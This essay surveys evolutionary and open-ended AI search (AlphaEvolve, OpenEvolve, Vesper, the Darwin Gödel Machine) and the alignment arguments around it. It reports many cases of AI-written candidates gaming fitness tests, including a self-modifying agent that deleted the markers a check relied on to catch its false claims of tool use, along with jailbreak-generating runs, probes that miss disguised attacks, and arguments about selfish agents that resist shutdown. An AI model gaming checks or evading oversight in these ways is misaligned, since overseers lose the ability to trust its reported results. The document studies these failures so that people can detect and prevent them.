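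In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that a superhuman intelligence must keep making discoveries. They define superhuman intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. A model that has learned a fixed collection of text can't keep making discoveries for ever, because an observer who knew the collection well enough would eventually find nothing new in its output. The model would have to propose its own ideas, test them against evidence and learn from the results.

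They define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer sees a series of artefacts, such as designs or strategies, and uses the earlier ones to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t. The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is an even later T′ that is harder to predict:

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

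It is learnable if seeing more of the series always helps, so that whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing random static is learnable but not novel, because once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, there is nothing more to learn. A television that someone keeps switching between unrelated channels may be novel, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

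By this definition, AlphaGo, a program that learned Go partly by playing against itself, was open-ended but confined to one game. An agent called AdA practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, and its behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off too, once its walkers can cross every possible course.

"Essential" seems too strong. A system could make enough discoveries to surpass people at every task and then never surprise anyone again, and it would still be superhuman. A more plausible claim is that a system must learn from something besides human records to go far beyond them. Hughes and colleagues also predicted that improvements from training on passive data alone would soon level off. Developers have since relied heavily on letting models attempt tasks and learn from the results, so recent models'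 progress doesn't test that prediction.

### What designers still choose and judge

Candidates that can fake a fitness test may also fool a search without a target, because designers still have to decide what counts as different, interesting or good enough to keep. Lehman and Stanley chose the final position as their measure of behaviour. Wang and colleagues chose the limits of 50 and 300 for POET, which had no fixed obstacle course but still scored every walker with a conventional fitness test. The walkers that froze in front of obstacles show that such a score can reward the wrong behaviour.

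Novelty search has one advantage for a designer who wants to check the result. Lehman and Stanley still had to test whether each robot had reached the exit, to know when to stop, but the test did not affect which robots left offspring. A robot that passed because of a flaw in the test would therefore not have left more offspring as a result.

The advantage shrinks when the search produces many candidates and the final test is imperfect. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has the ability and passes, while one in 1,000 lacks it and passes by a trick. Ten of every eleven candidates that pass will lack the ability, even though selection never favoured the trick.

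A simple test can reliably show whether a search has found the exit of a maze. Clune relies on people to recognise general intelligence, but the experience with ELIZA suggests that they may see it too readily. They may also miss it, and Clune warns that the first scientist to succeed "may not know they have finally stumbled upon the key ingredients until afterwards". He expects the result to be a large black box, and the environments that produced it may be just as hard to understand. In one of his group's experiments, a network generated images that trained another network to recognise handwritten digits four times as fast as real examples did, although the images looked nothing like digits to a person.

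Hughes and colleagues reply that an open-ended system has to remain understandable. If people can no longer follow what it produces, they can't learn from it, so by definition it is no longer open-ended for them. They argue that designers should therefore build systems that explain themselves, teach their users and draw attention to important surprises. They see this as part of making the systems useful as well as safe, and point out that people have become better at playing against AlphaGo by studying its moves.

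This definition makes understanding a requirement but doesn't tell designers how to meet it. It also requires only that people get better at predicting the system, which they could do without being able to judge its work. Someone might learn to predict an adviser's recommendations accurately and still not know whether they were sound. People who learned from AlphaGo could check what they had learned by playing games, but many discoveries have no comparable test. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to steer such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

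Some researchers suggest that language models could stand in for human observers, since the models have learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting. A search could then run much faster than on Picbreeder, where a person has to choose at every step. But the model's ratings would then be a fitness test, and selection would favour anything the model rated highly, whether or not it would interest a person.

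## When a language model proposes the variations

Researchers also use language models to make the mutations in evolutionary search. Random mutation works badly when the candidates are computer programs. If each character can be any of 100 symbols, there are 10⁴⁰ possible lines of 20 characters, so random changes will practically never insert one particular useful line. A language model has learned from human code which lines tend to belong together. It can replace a program's whole method in a single edit, and the new version will often still run.

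Google DeepMind's FunSearch showed in 2024 that this could lead to new mathematics by finding new solutions to the cap set problem, a puzzle about choosing as many points as possible from a many-dimensional grid without putting three in a line. AlphaEvolve succeeded it in 2025. The table gives the main differences between the two, according to AlphaEvolve's developers. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reprints their comparison.

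| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language-model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Benefit from larger language models | None | Yes |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

### AlphaEvolve's loop

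According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem in ordinary language, an initial program that usually solves the problem badly, and the code for the fitness test, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify.

AlphaEvolve and its imitators then repeat five steps, which Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) set out in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*:

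1. The system picks one or more parents from a database of earlier programs, with a preference for high scores.
2. It assembles a prompt from the parents' code, the description of the problem and instructions for improving the code.
3. A language model replies with an edit.
4. The fitness test runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program and its score in the database.

The language model performs mutation, and it can also perform crossover because a prompt can include several earlier programs. Selection still depends only on the score. To stop one early success from taking over the population, AlphaEvolve divides it into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, has five islands by default. It draws 70 per cent of parents from the top fifth of an island and the rest from lower down.

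A candidate can be a program that generates an answer, rather than the answer itself. Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. An ordinary search would add and remove links, whereas AlphaEvolve can vary programs that generate networks. A short program can describe the best network because it is highly regular, but countless mediocre networks have no short description. Searching among programs therefore favours orderly answers, which helps if the best answers are orderly.

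Calling a language model is much slower than checking a network, however, so Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for an answer. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score is that of the best construction it finds. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick tests. Programs that explore widely may do well early in a run, while programs that make fine adjustments may do well later. People can't easily interpret the programs, but they can still examine the final construction.

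### Results in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. In the examples below, a larger number is better.

| Problem | Earlier best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere of equal size in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points in a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
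| The same in a 100 × 100 grid | 160 | 164 |
| Points in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid with no five on a sphere or plane | 27 | 28 |
| Volume of a solid that can pass two turns in a corridor | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |

These are records, and some may be far from the best possible. In 11 dimensions, for example, mathematicians have proved only that the number of spheres can't exceed 868. AlphaEvolve failed to improve some of the bounds it tried. Georgiev and colleagues think it works best where standard ideas are enough but nobody has had time to find the right combination, and that it is probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

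Google DeepMind has made larger claims for the system, including improvements to matrix multiplication methods that had stood for over 50 years. In 2026 Google researchers also reported better lower bounds for several Ramsey numbers, the sizes at which certain patterns become unavoidable in a network. Anyone with the finished construction can verify that it works, though a company's account of how easily its system found the construction is hard to check.

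Others have obtained results without Google's system. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill grids with as many ones as possible. No choice of three rows and three columns could have a one at all nine crossings. A grid of 11 rows and 21 columns has 219,450 such choices, so a computer can check them all quickly. OpenEvolve found a valid grid of this size with 116 ones, which is the maximum because mathematicians had already proved that none could have more. The search established the maximum for two other sizes in the same way, and it cost less than $30 per size.

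For 41 other sizes, the search found valid grids that may not be the best. In a separate trial on seven sizes with known answers, it reached the maximum for only four, which is a reason for caution about the 41. Counting both known and new maximums, seven programs reached one, and two of those did little more than print a stored grid. That would be faking in a test for a general method, but the goal here was the grid itself.

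### What people still supplied

The users' knowledge still mattered alongside the language model's. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. For the 64 × 64 grid, they told it that the best arrangements were probably nearly symmetrical, with most points near the edge. In another problem, it beat the record only after they gave it code for a known construction.

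Sometimes a much smaller hint was enough. In a problem about finding small sets of points in a grid of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that someone had left out about q√q, but not how. It soon found constructions that left out about that many.

It is also hard to tell what the language model already knew. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a construction very close to one in a published paper that the researchers had not explicitly given it. The researchers were impressed, but the model could have learned the idea from its training text. An evolutionary search that starts from random strings doesn't raise this doubt.

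The fitness test could also override users' instructions. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The answer is n + 2√n − 3 when n is a perfect square, or 2,112 tiles for n = 2025. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for every n but scored it only on perfect squares. It found the best arrangement for perfect squares but performed inconsistently on other values of n.

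### Exploits with programming knowledge

In Bäuerle and colleagues' study, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months, and exploits were a frequent cause of failure. One participant said that a candidate had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". A Python program can define a new type of object and set the number returned as its length. A test that checks the length of such an object gets whatever number the candidate's code supplies, so the result can be wrong even though the test's code is unchanged.

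Random mutation would be very unlikely to produce this exploit, because the exploit requires several pieces of code that work together. For a language model, writing it is routine programming. The knowledge that helps a model write better candidates also includes how tests work and how they fail.

Other exploits depended on approximations in the test. Georgiev and colleagues once let AlphaEvolve propose any mathematical function and scored each one by numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve from a limited number of points. The estimate can be far off if the function changes wildly between those points. AlphaEvolve always settled on highly irregular functions with impossibly high scores. Similarly, a test that checks a curve at only some points can miss places where it breaks a rule.

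Some exploits needed no special knowledge. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined a search for better ways to schedule 300 database transactions. The winning program scheduled only three and scored five times as high as the baseline, much as a GenProg candidate had met a sorting requirement by returning an empty list. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the exploit, and over a third of all candidates got the same score.

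A subtler case in the same study involved programs that planned how to send data across a network cheaply. The simulator calculated the cost from information that each program submitted about the network, instead of from the network it had been given, so a program could lower its calculated cost by submitting false information. A check on delivery didn't catch this because the plans delivered all the data.

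### Better scores, missed attacks

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, applied AlphaEvolve to probe design, which has no simple right answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. Theirs were meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, without flagging ordinary requests. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design and tried about 2,500 others. It closed about half the gap between the original design's error and that of the best possible probe.

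The gain on new data was smaller than the improvement in the score had suggested. Some probes do better than others of the same design because of the random numbers used to start their training, and the search had partly selected for luck. The researchers reduced this problem by training each design several times before scoring it. (A probe that people had designed did about as well as the evolved one, so the search had saved effort more than it had surpassed human design.)

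The overall error also hid a loss in performance. The table compares the starting design with two that AlphaEvolve found, all tested on data not used for training or selection.

| | Starting design | Early evolved design | Final evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Attacks missed when disguised by known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |

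A jailbreak rewords a request to get round a model's safeguards. The score used in the search left out jailbreaks, and the evolved designs were worse at detecting them than the design they came from. A designer who looked only at the overall error would have seen steady progress and missed this. Individual probes vary, and the search ran only once at full scale, so the exact figures may not repeat.

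Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to find jailbreaks to test the probes. In early runs it sometimes produced extremely long prompts that crashed the servers, because the test counted a missing reply as a success. They changed the test to count a missing reply as a failure. They found such surprises common enough to recommend starting with a small run and checking measures the search isn't optimising before starting a larger one.

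### Critics and inspectors

A language model can also look for weaknesses in the test. The system that Bäuerle and colleagues studied had a critic that read each experiment before it started and warned about exploits the developers had seen before. The researchers, who all work at Google DeepMind, report that the critic was effective at identifying common exploits, but they describe the evidence for their tools as limited. The study had no comparison group without the critic. Exploits still appeared often during the runs, and one mathematician said that when a search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. A critic that works from a list of known exploits is also likely to miss new ones.

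Ishibashi and colleagues built a system, Vesper, that inspects candidates after testing them. A second language model reads each candidate's code and keeps suspected exploits from becoming parents. They tried it on packing 26 circles into a square of side 1, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii. The circles' total area can't exceed the square's, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Without inspection, the stronger of their two models produced scores above ten billion.

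The table shows results from their simpler set-up, in which the models could not consult a database of past attempts. Every condition had the same budget and only two runs. To find the best valid score in the conditions without inspection, the researchers excluded scores above 3.

| Model writing the candidates | Inspection | Candidates per run | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
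| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

The stronger model's best results were equal with and without inspection once the impossible scores are excluded, so Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that inspection helped it holds only if those scores count. When the models could consult the database, the inspector flagged 16.6 per cent of the stronger model's candidates, and the best valid score was slightly lower with inspection than without it. Inspection also used tokens that could have generated more candidates. It did keep the absurd scores out of the results, but a rule against scores above 2.88 would have done the same without using any tokens. Such a rule would not catch an exploit that scores 2.7, and most problems have no known upper limit.

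The weaker model's figure of 0 per cent is less certain than it looks, because the same model did the inspecting and could have missed the kinds of exploits it tended to write. But it produced no impossible scores without inspection, so the difference between the two models is probably real, at least for blatant exploits.

Other remedies don't rely on a language model's judgment. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that they should have restricted AlphaEvolve to functions made of flat steps of fixed width. The area under such a function is a simple sum, which rules out any exploit that depends on gaps between sampled points. However, the restriction also excludes some possible answers.

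Oved and colleagues reran the winning programs and counted the transactions each one scheduled, which immediately exposed the exploit. On the network problem, rerunning the programs only reproduced the false costs, so the researchers had to compare the network in each plan with the real one. Repeating a test can show that a result was lucky, but to detect faked results they had to check something they had assumed to be true in the first test.

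For a few mathematical results, Georgiev and colleagues could also obtain proofs. When AlphaEvolve found a promising construction for grids of any prime size, they used Deep Think, another Google system, to derive a formula for the number of points and prove it. They compared the formula with actual counts, and in one three-dimensional case used a third system to turn the argument into a formal proof. In four dimensions the proofs were too difficult for the third system, and there was no exact formula to compare with the counts, so people had to check the proofs by hand.

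### Agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine does not separate the candidate from the system that improves it. This 2025 program, which keeps an archive of its earlier versions, evolves coding agents that combine a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. An agent proposes changes to its own code, and tests on programming problems show whether the new version does better. The language model stays the same, so any improvement comes from the code around it.

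Its developers reported large gains on programming benchmarks, and also an exploit. They had asked the system to fix a fault in which the agent falsely claimed to have used a tool, such as one for running tests. Their check relied on markers in the agent's records. One version removed the markers, which stopped the check from detecting the fault but did not fix it.

An agent that can rewrite itself may be able to rewrite the parts that report on its behaviour. A fitness test that relies on those reports is then partly under the agent's control, even if the agent can't edit the test's own code. The remedy is to record the agent's actions from outside, with software it can't edit. Vesper's agents also work with real files, each starting from a folder that contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that exploits are a particular risk when agents can inspect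 and change the machinery that evaluates them.

Some systems evolve the search method as well as the programs. EvoX, one of three that Oved and colleagues compared, evolves its rule for selecting parents. The extra flexibility made little difference in their experiments. On the task where evolution helped most, EvoX beat independent sampling by 28 per cent, and the simpler OpenEvolve did so by 27 per cent.

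### How much of the work evolution does

If a language model can write a good program at the first attempt, selection and heredity may add little. Researchers usually test this by comparing evolution with independent sampling, in which the model writes many programs from the problem description alone and the best one is kept. They give each method the same number of candidates. Oved and colleagues object that candidates don't all take the same amount of compute, because an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and grows during the run.

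The researchers counted tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, in 600 logged runs with three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each evolved candidate took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With the same number of tokens, sampling should therefore get about six attempts for each evolved candidate. The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best from sampling when both used the same number of tokens. The range covers the three systems, after the researchers removed exploits.

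| Task | Evolution ÷ sampling |
|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle is as large as possible | 1.23–1.28 |
| Sending data across a network | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language-model servers | 1.00 |

Evolution was ahead by 5 per cent or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and system, and slightly behind on another. On scheduling transactions, removing exploits mattered far more than the fairer budget. One system's fivefold advantage fell to 2 per cent when its programs had to schedule every transaction.

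A language model makes these results possible because its first drafts already contain much of the improvement that selection once had to accumulate. If the candidates were random text, independent samples would almost never contain a working program, and without heredity the search would get nowhere. With a language model, credit for a good result belongs largely to the model's training and to the people who wrote the text it learned from.

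The comparison probably understates what evolution can do in a long run. It covered only about a fifth of the logged evolutionary search, because the researchers had too few independent samples to match the rest. By that point, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still gaining. The main experiments also used a single, fairly small language model. The pattern was the same with a second model on the two mathematical tasks, but results with a third showed that the size of the advantage depends on the model. We also can't tell from these experiments how sampling would do on the hardest of AlphaEvolve's problems, where small improvements on a record matter.

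Vesper's results suggest that some of the search has moved inside the proposer. With the same language model and the same 40 million tokens, OpenEvolve produced 1,510 quick candidates and reached 2.541 on the circle problem. Vesper without inspection produced 452 and reached 2.636, slightly above the best human result of 2.634. Its agents ran their code, read the errors and made corrections before submitting anything. This is also variation and selection, but it happens within a single candidate and uses the model's judgment as well as the score.

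### Evolving the language model itself

Evolutionary search can also adjust a language model's weights. In 2025 researchers reported using evolution strategies to fine-tune models with billions of weights. They claimed several advantages over reinforcement learning, including that the models were less prone to exploit the score.

A plausible reason is that an evolution strategy improves the average score of many slightly different versions of a model, so it favours behaviour that survives small changes to the weights. Suppose an exploit adds 10 points to a model's score but works in only 5 per cent of the versions, while a real improvement adds 1 point and works in 80 per cent. The exploit raises the average by 0.5 and the real improvement raises it by 0.8, so selection favours the real improvement.

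The advantage disappears if the exploit is easy. If the same exploit works in half the altered models, it adds 5 points and wins comfortably. Averaging over weights protects against fragile exploits, such as ones that need an exact sequence of words, but it doesn't correct a test that rewards the wrong thing. Simple exploits like returning an empty list would probably survive.

### Whether knowledge makes fakery likelier

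Limited evidence suggests that a more capable proposer produces more exploits. Ishibashi and colleagues compared only two models on one task, but the mathematicians' experience supports the same conclusion, since random edits could not produce a redefined list. Better training may make models less likely to write such code. Most of the stronger model's candidates were not flagged, and a model, unlike a random mutation, can at least be given an instruction not to exploit the test.

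Even if a language model rarely writes exploits, selection could make a search almost always end in one. If one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit, a search of 2,500 candidates has a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one. If that exploit earns the highest score, the system will include it in later prompts as an example of success, and the model will then write variations on it.

Exploits may also be harder to see. A score of ten billion or a fivefold improvement is obviously suspicious, but on the network problem, the false price tags raised one system's apparent advantage over sampling only from 5 to 8 per cent, which looked like ordinary progress. Reading the code doesn't necessarily help, because AlphaEvolve's programs can run to thousands of lines. Comments can also make the code harder to follow. Late in the search for probes, the best programs contained references to "Holographic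 Attention" and other obscure ideas, probably because one of the prompts included a request for something crazy.

The mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study mostly judged candidates by looking at the constructions and at pictures of them, and seldom read the programs. This works when they want the construction itself and know what a good one looks like. It is much less useful when they want a program that will work on future problems, because a program can produce a perfect picture for one problem using a method that will fail on later ones.

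## Motives and experience

An evolved candidate can have the ability its designers wanted but use it for something they didn't want. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe an agent rewarded for reaching the door in each of a series of mazes. Every door is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will get the same score, and both can find their way through a maze. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the second agent will use the same skill to reach a red object instead of the door.

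The agent can navigate, so this isn't fakery. Blue doors would expose the difference, but only if someone thinks to include them, and a few may not be enough. If one maze in 1,000 has a blue door and each candidate runs through 100 mazes, about 90 per cent of the candidates that seek red things will never encounter a blue door.

A candidate may also have no aim. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally for plans or actions that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. A candidate that follows good rules of thumb might not be an optimizer either. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so two candidates that behave identically in every test may still differ in what they pursue, or in whether they pursue anything.

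Researchers therefore distinguish outer alignment, which means making the score match what the designers want, from inner alignment, which means making the candidate's own objective match the score. A perfect fitness test would solve outer alignment but not inner alignment.

### Selected for one thing, wanting another

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second problem with human beings. Roughly speaking, natural selection favours organisms according to how well they and their relatives spread their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, follow built-in responses that worked in the past. People make plans, but hardly anyone plans to make their genes more common, and some decide not to have children. Selection for reproduction therefore produced minds that pursue other things, and selection for a score might do the same. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison only "an evocative analogy"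 and, to some extent, an existence proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on it more heavily in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use it to warn anyone who expects to get friendly AI by continually selecting for friendly responses.

One objection is that many people do want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, a supplement on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that sperm banks have to pay donors, and that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. They also imagine a treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery, without changing the child's personality. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which suggests to them that people care about children and family and not about genes.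 Caring about family used to spread genes fairly reliably, but technology keeps giving people new ways to get what they want without spreading their genes. An AI that cared about friendliness only as much as people care about genetic fitness might likewise invent something that satisfied its own wants and was no use to us.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay written after the book, objects that natural selection favours traits, whatever material carries them. If it favoured DNA molecules themselves, cells should contain many spare copies of the genome, since these would burden them very little. Human red blood cells instead discard their nuclei. If selection favours traits, a child without DNA who resembles its parents, and whose own children resemble it, is a success. The thought experiment therefore depends on whether the new machinery is inherited, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't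 specify.

Contraception is a better example, since it prevents any offspring. The essay argues in response that most people want a future populated by others like themselves, and that an obsession with reproducing might have left our ancestors less time for other things that helped their children survive. A reader commented that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, so whether they count as aligned with evolution is a matter of interpretation. But the same reader would probably call an AI misaligned if it had that relationship to its training signal.

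The essay's strongest objection is that evolution had no way to make people want to spread their genes. A genome would have to make an adult want something highly abstract, whatever environment the adult grew up in. None of our distant ancestors had the concept of a gene, so none of them could want to spread one, and selection can't favour a motive that nobody has. People came to want things they could perceive, such as food, sex and company. Likewise, if candidates in a simulated world can't detect the quality its designers want, selection can't make them aim at it, and they will aim at something else.

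### Evolving a genome and training a network

Critics of the analogy also point out that gradient descent adjusts a neural network directly at every step, while natural selection adjusts a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for itself. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) estimates that a brain making only two changes to itself per second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Natural selection then adjusts the genome slightly, and death erases what the individual learned, except for what culture preserves. Pope thinks this arrangement made a large gap between fitness and human wants easy to predict, and that no sensible developer would copy it.

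He also argues that each person starts learning afresh, so a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are products of two separate training runs. A difference between them therefore doesn't show how a single trained system will behave somewhere new. The usual story, that evolution trained people in one environment and then released them into another where they misbehaved, confuses these two situations. Pope considers the way individual people acquire their values a much more informative comparison.

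This is a good criticism of the story, but it doesn't cover every case. People who were adults when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 had formed their desires in a world without it, and many of them took it. Learning within a lifetime isn't entirely reassuring either. Most people who believe heroin would be intensely rewarding have no wish to try it, because they have become attached to particular people and activities rather than to reward itself. A system trained by reward could also become attached to things that merely went along with the reward, like the red doors.

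In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes disputes a different part of the comparison. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He says the analogy requires that an automated search finds the AGI, that the search does most of the design work, and that the finished system can think without the search still running. He doubts that all three will hold. People who wanted to build a flapping machine studied wings and aerodynamics instead of searching over body plans by breeding. He thinks automated search is best at designing things that are very complicated but take little computation to run, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run and rest on a few simple principles, so he expects people to write them. The programmers' code would then correspond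 to the genome and training to a lifetime's learning, with no counterpart to evolution.

Byrnes admits that GPT-3, a language model produced by an automated search, could learn in a limited sense from the text in front of it, though he didn't think this was the right kind of learning for AGI. He also says that very difficult problems of inner alignment remain however people build AGI. His argument is about how AGI will come about, so it gives no assurance about AGI's goals.

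How strong these objections are for evolutionary search depends on what evolves. An evolution strategy that adjusts the weights of a finished network is much like ordinary training. But the AI-generating algorithms that Clune proposes would search for learners and leave most of the design to the search, so they would meet all three of Byrnes's conditions. In Ellefsen's food experiment, the experimenters decided what counted as reward and punishment. If selection had shaped that too, as it did for animals, the experimenters would not have chosen what the networks learned to seek.

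*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that even poor evidence from AI systems is better than an analogy with evolution. Someone who wants to know how many people died in a particular war should look at reports from that war, not at the average for all wars. Likewise, researchers who want to know how AI systems generalise can now train them in various ways and observe the results. This is sound advice about language models, but nobody has yet evolved a mind from scratch in a computer, so natural evolution is still the only example for that project. The essay accepts that evolution supports the weak conclusion that when a selection process produces something with goals, those goals may differ from what the process selected for. Even this gives designers reason to worry if they can't inspect a candidate's goals.

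### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will undergo selection even when nobody sets up a search, because companies and armies compete. Systems differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others, so the three conditions for natural selection hold. Designs can spread through imitation, without copying. For example, Chrome's design spread to a rival product when Microsoft built its Edge browser on the same technology.

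Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at others' expense, whatever its intentions. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and a program that takes over someone's job often is too. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and occasionally something more profitable, so buyers will tend to prefer them and other companies will copy them. A system can also spread by being useful, or by only appearing useful.

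As a hypothetical example, if rule-breaking agents make up 1 per cent of the population and spread 1 per cent faster per generation than the others, they will be in the majority after about 460 generations. That takes about 230 years with a new generation every six months, but just over three days if AI systems redesign themselves every ten minutes. If inspectors find and withdraw 2 per cent of the rule-breakers in each generation, however, the rule-breakers' share of the population shrinks.

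*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks by Boudry and Friederich, centres on whether anything like those inspectors will exist. They accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from mating. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks's premises require only this broad kind of selection, while his conclusion relies on the blind kind that shaped lions. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction is crucial to a prediction about selfishness.

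By one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. This has been true of AI systems so far, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, so AI development follows a family tree of small inherited changes less closely than natural evolution does. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

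Competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous, either. Air travel has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators demand precautions. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its makers understand it so poorly. But breeders managed to tame animals without understanding heredity. (They had accidents, such as potatoes that turned poisonous.)

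Domestication works only as well as the breeders' measurements. A breeder can see when a dog bites, and airlines became safer partly because crashes are impossible to hide. But the buyer of an AI agent may see only the profit it makes. If that profit came from undetected fraud, the buyer will be selecting for fraud without anyone wanting it. This is still directed selection, even though the score is misleading.

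Boudry and Friederich answer the objection that an intelligent system could pretend to be docile by arguing that such a system would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's digital organisms are a partial counterexample. They evolved to get past his test without having any intentions, though he noticed and eventually stopped it. They were also only half domesticated, since they copied themselves between tests.

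Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection will favour those that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would remove Hendrycks's reason for expecting selfishness, though the systems' plans might not benefit us.

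### Looking sentient

A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Scientists look for signs of sentience in animals by watching their behaviour, for instance whether they tend their wounds or give up food to avoid a shock. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have pointed out that this approach fails for language models, a difficulty they call the gaming problem. A model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people describing their feelings, so it can produce whatever behaviour people find persuasive, whether or not it feels anything.

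Eric Schwitzgebel, also a philosopher, makes a related argument by comparing such systems to mimics in nature. A wasp's yellow and black stripes are a reliable sign that it can sting. Hoverflies have no sting, but they have similar stripes because birds that avoid wasps also avoid insects that look like wasps. A hoverfly's stripes are therefore no evidence that it can sting. Similarly, if a machine shows the outward signs of consciousness because those signs impress people, nobody can infer from them that it is conscious.

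Selecting candidates for a behaviour can destroy its value as evidence of sentience. If 90 per cent of sentient candidates would plead not to be switched off, but only 1 per cent of the others would, a plea multiplies the odds that a candidate is sentient by 90. If the designers then keep the candidates that plead, this at first favours sentient ones, but any simpler way of producing the same words spreads equally well. Once 90 per cent of non-sentient candidates also plead, a plea no longer changes the odds.

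The argument implies that a mimic's behaviour is not evidence either way about whether it feels anything. Nobody knows what sentience requires, and even a program as simple as ELIZA moved people. This weakens the possible reply that the easiest way to seem sentient in every situation is to be sentient, much as the easiest way to add any two numbers is to be able to add. With addition, we know what is required and how to check the answers. Companies may also find that people prefer products that seem to have feelings. Hendrycks suggests that some AI systems may take on human traits that appeal to our compassion, and that governments might respond by giving them rights.

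### Candidates that have never met a human

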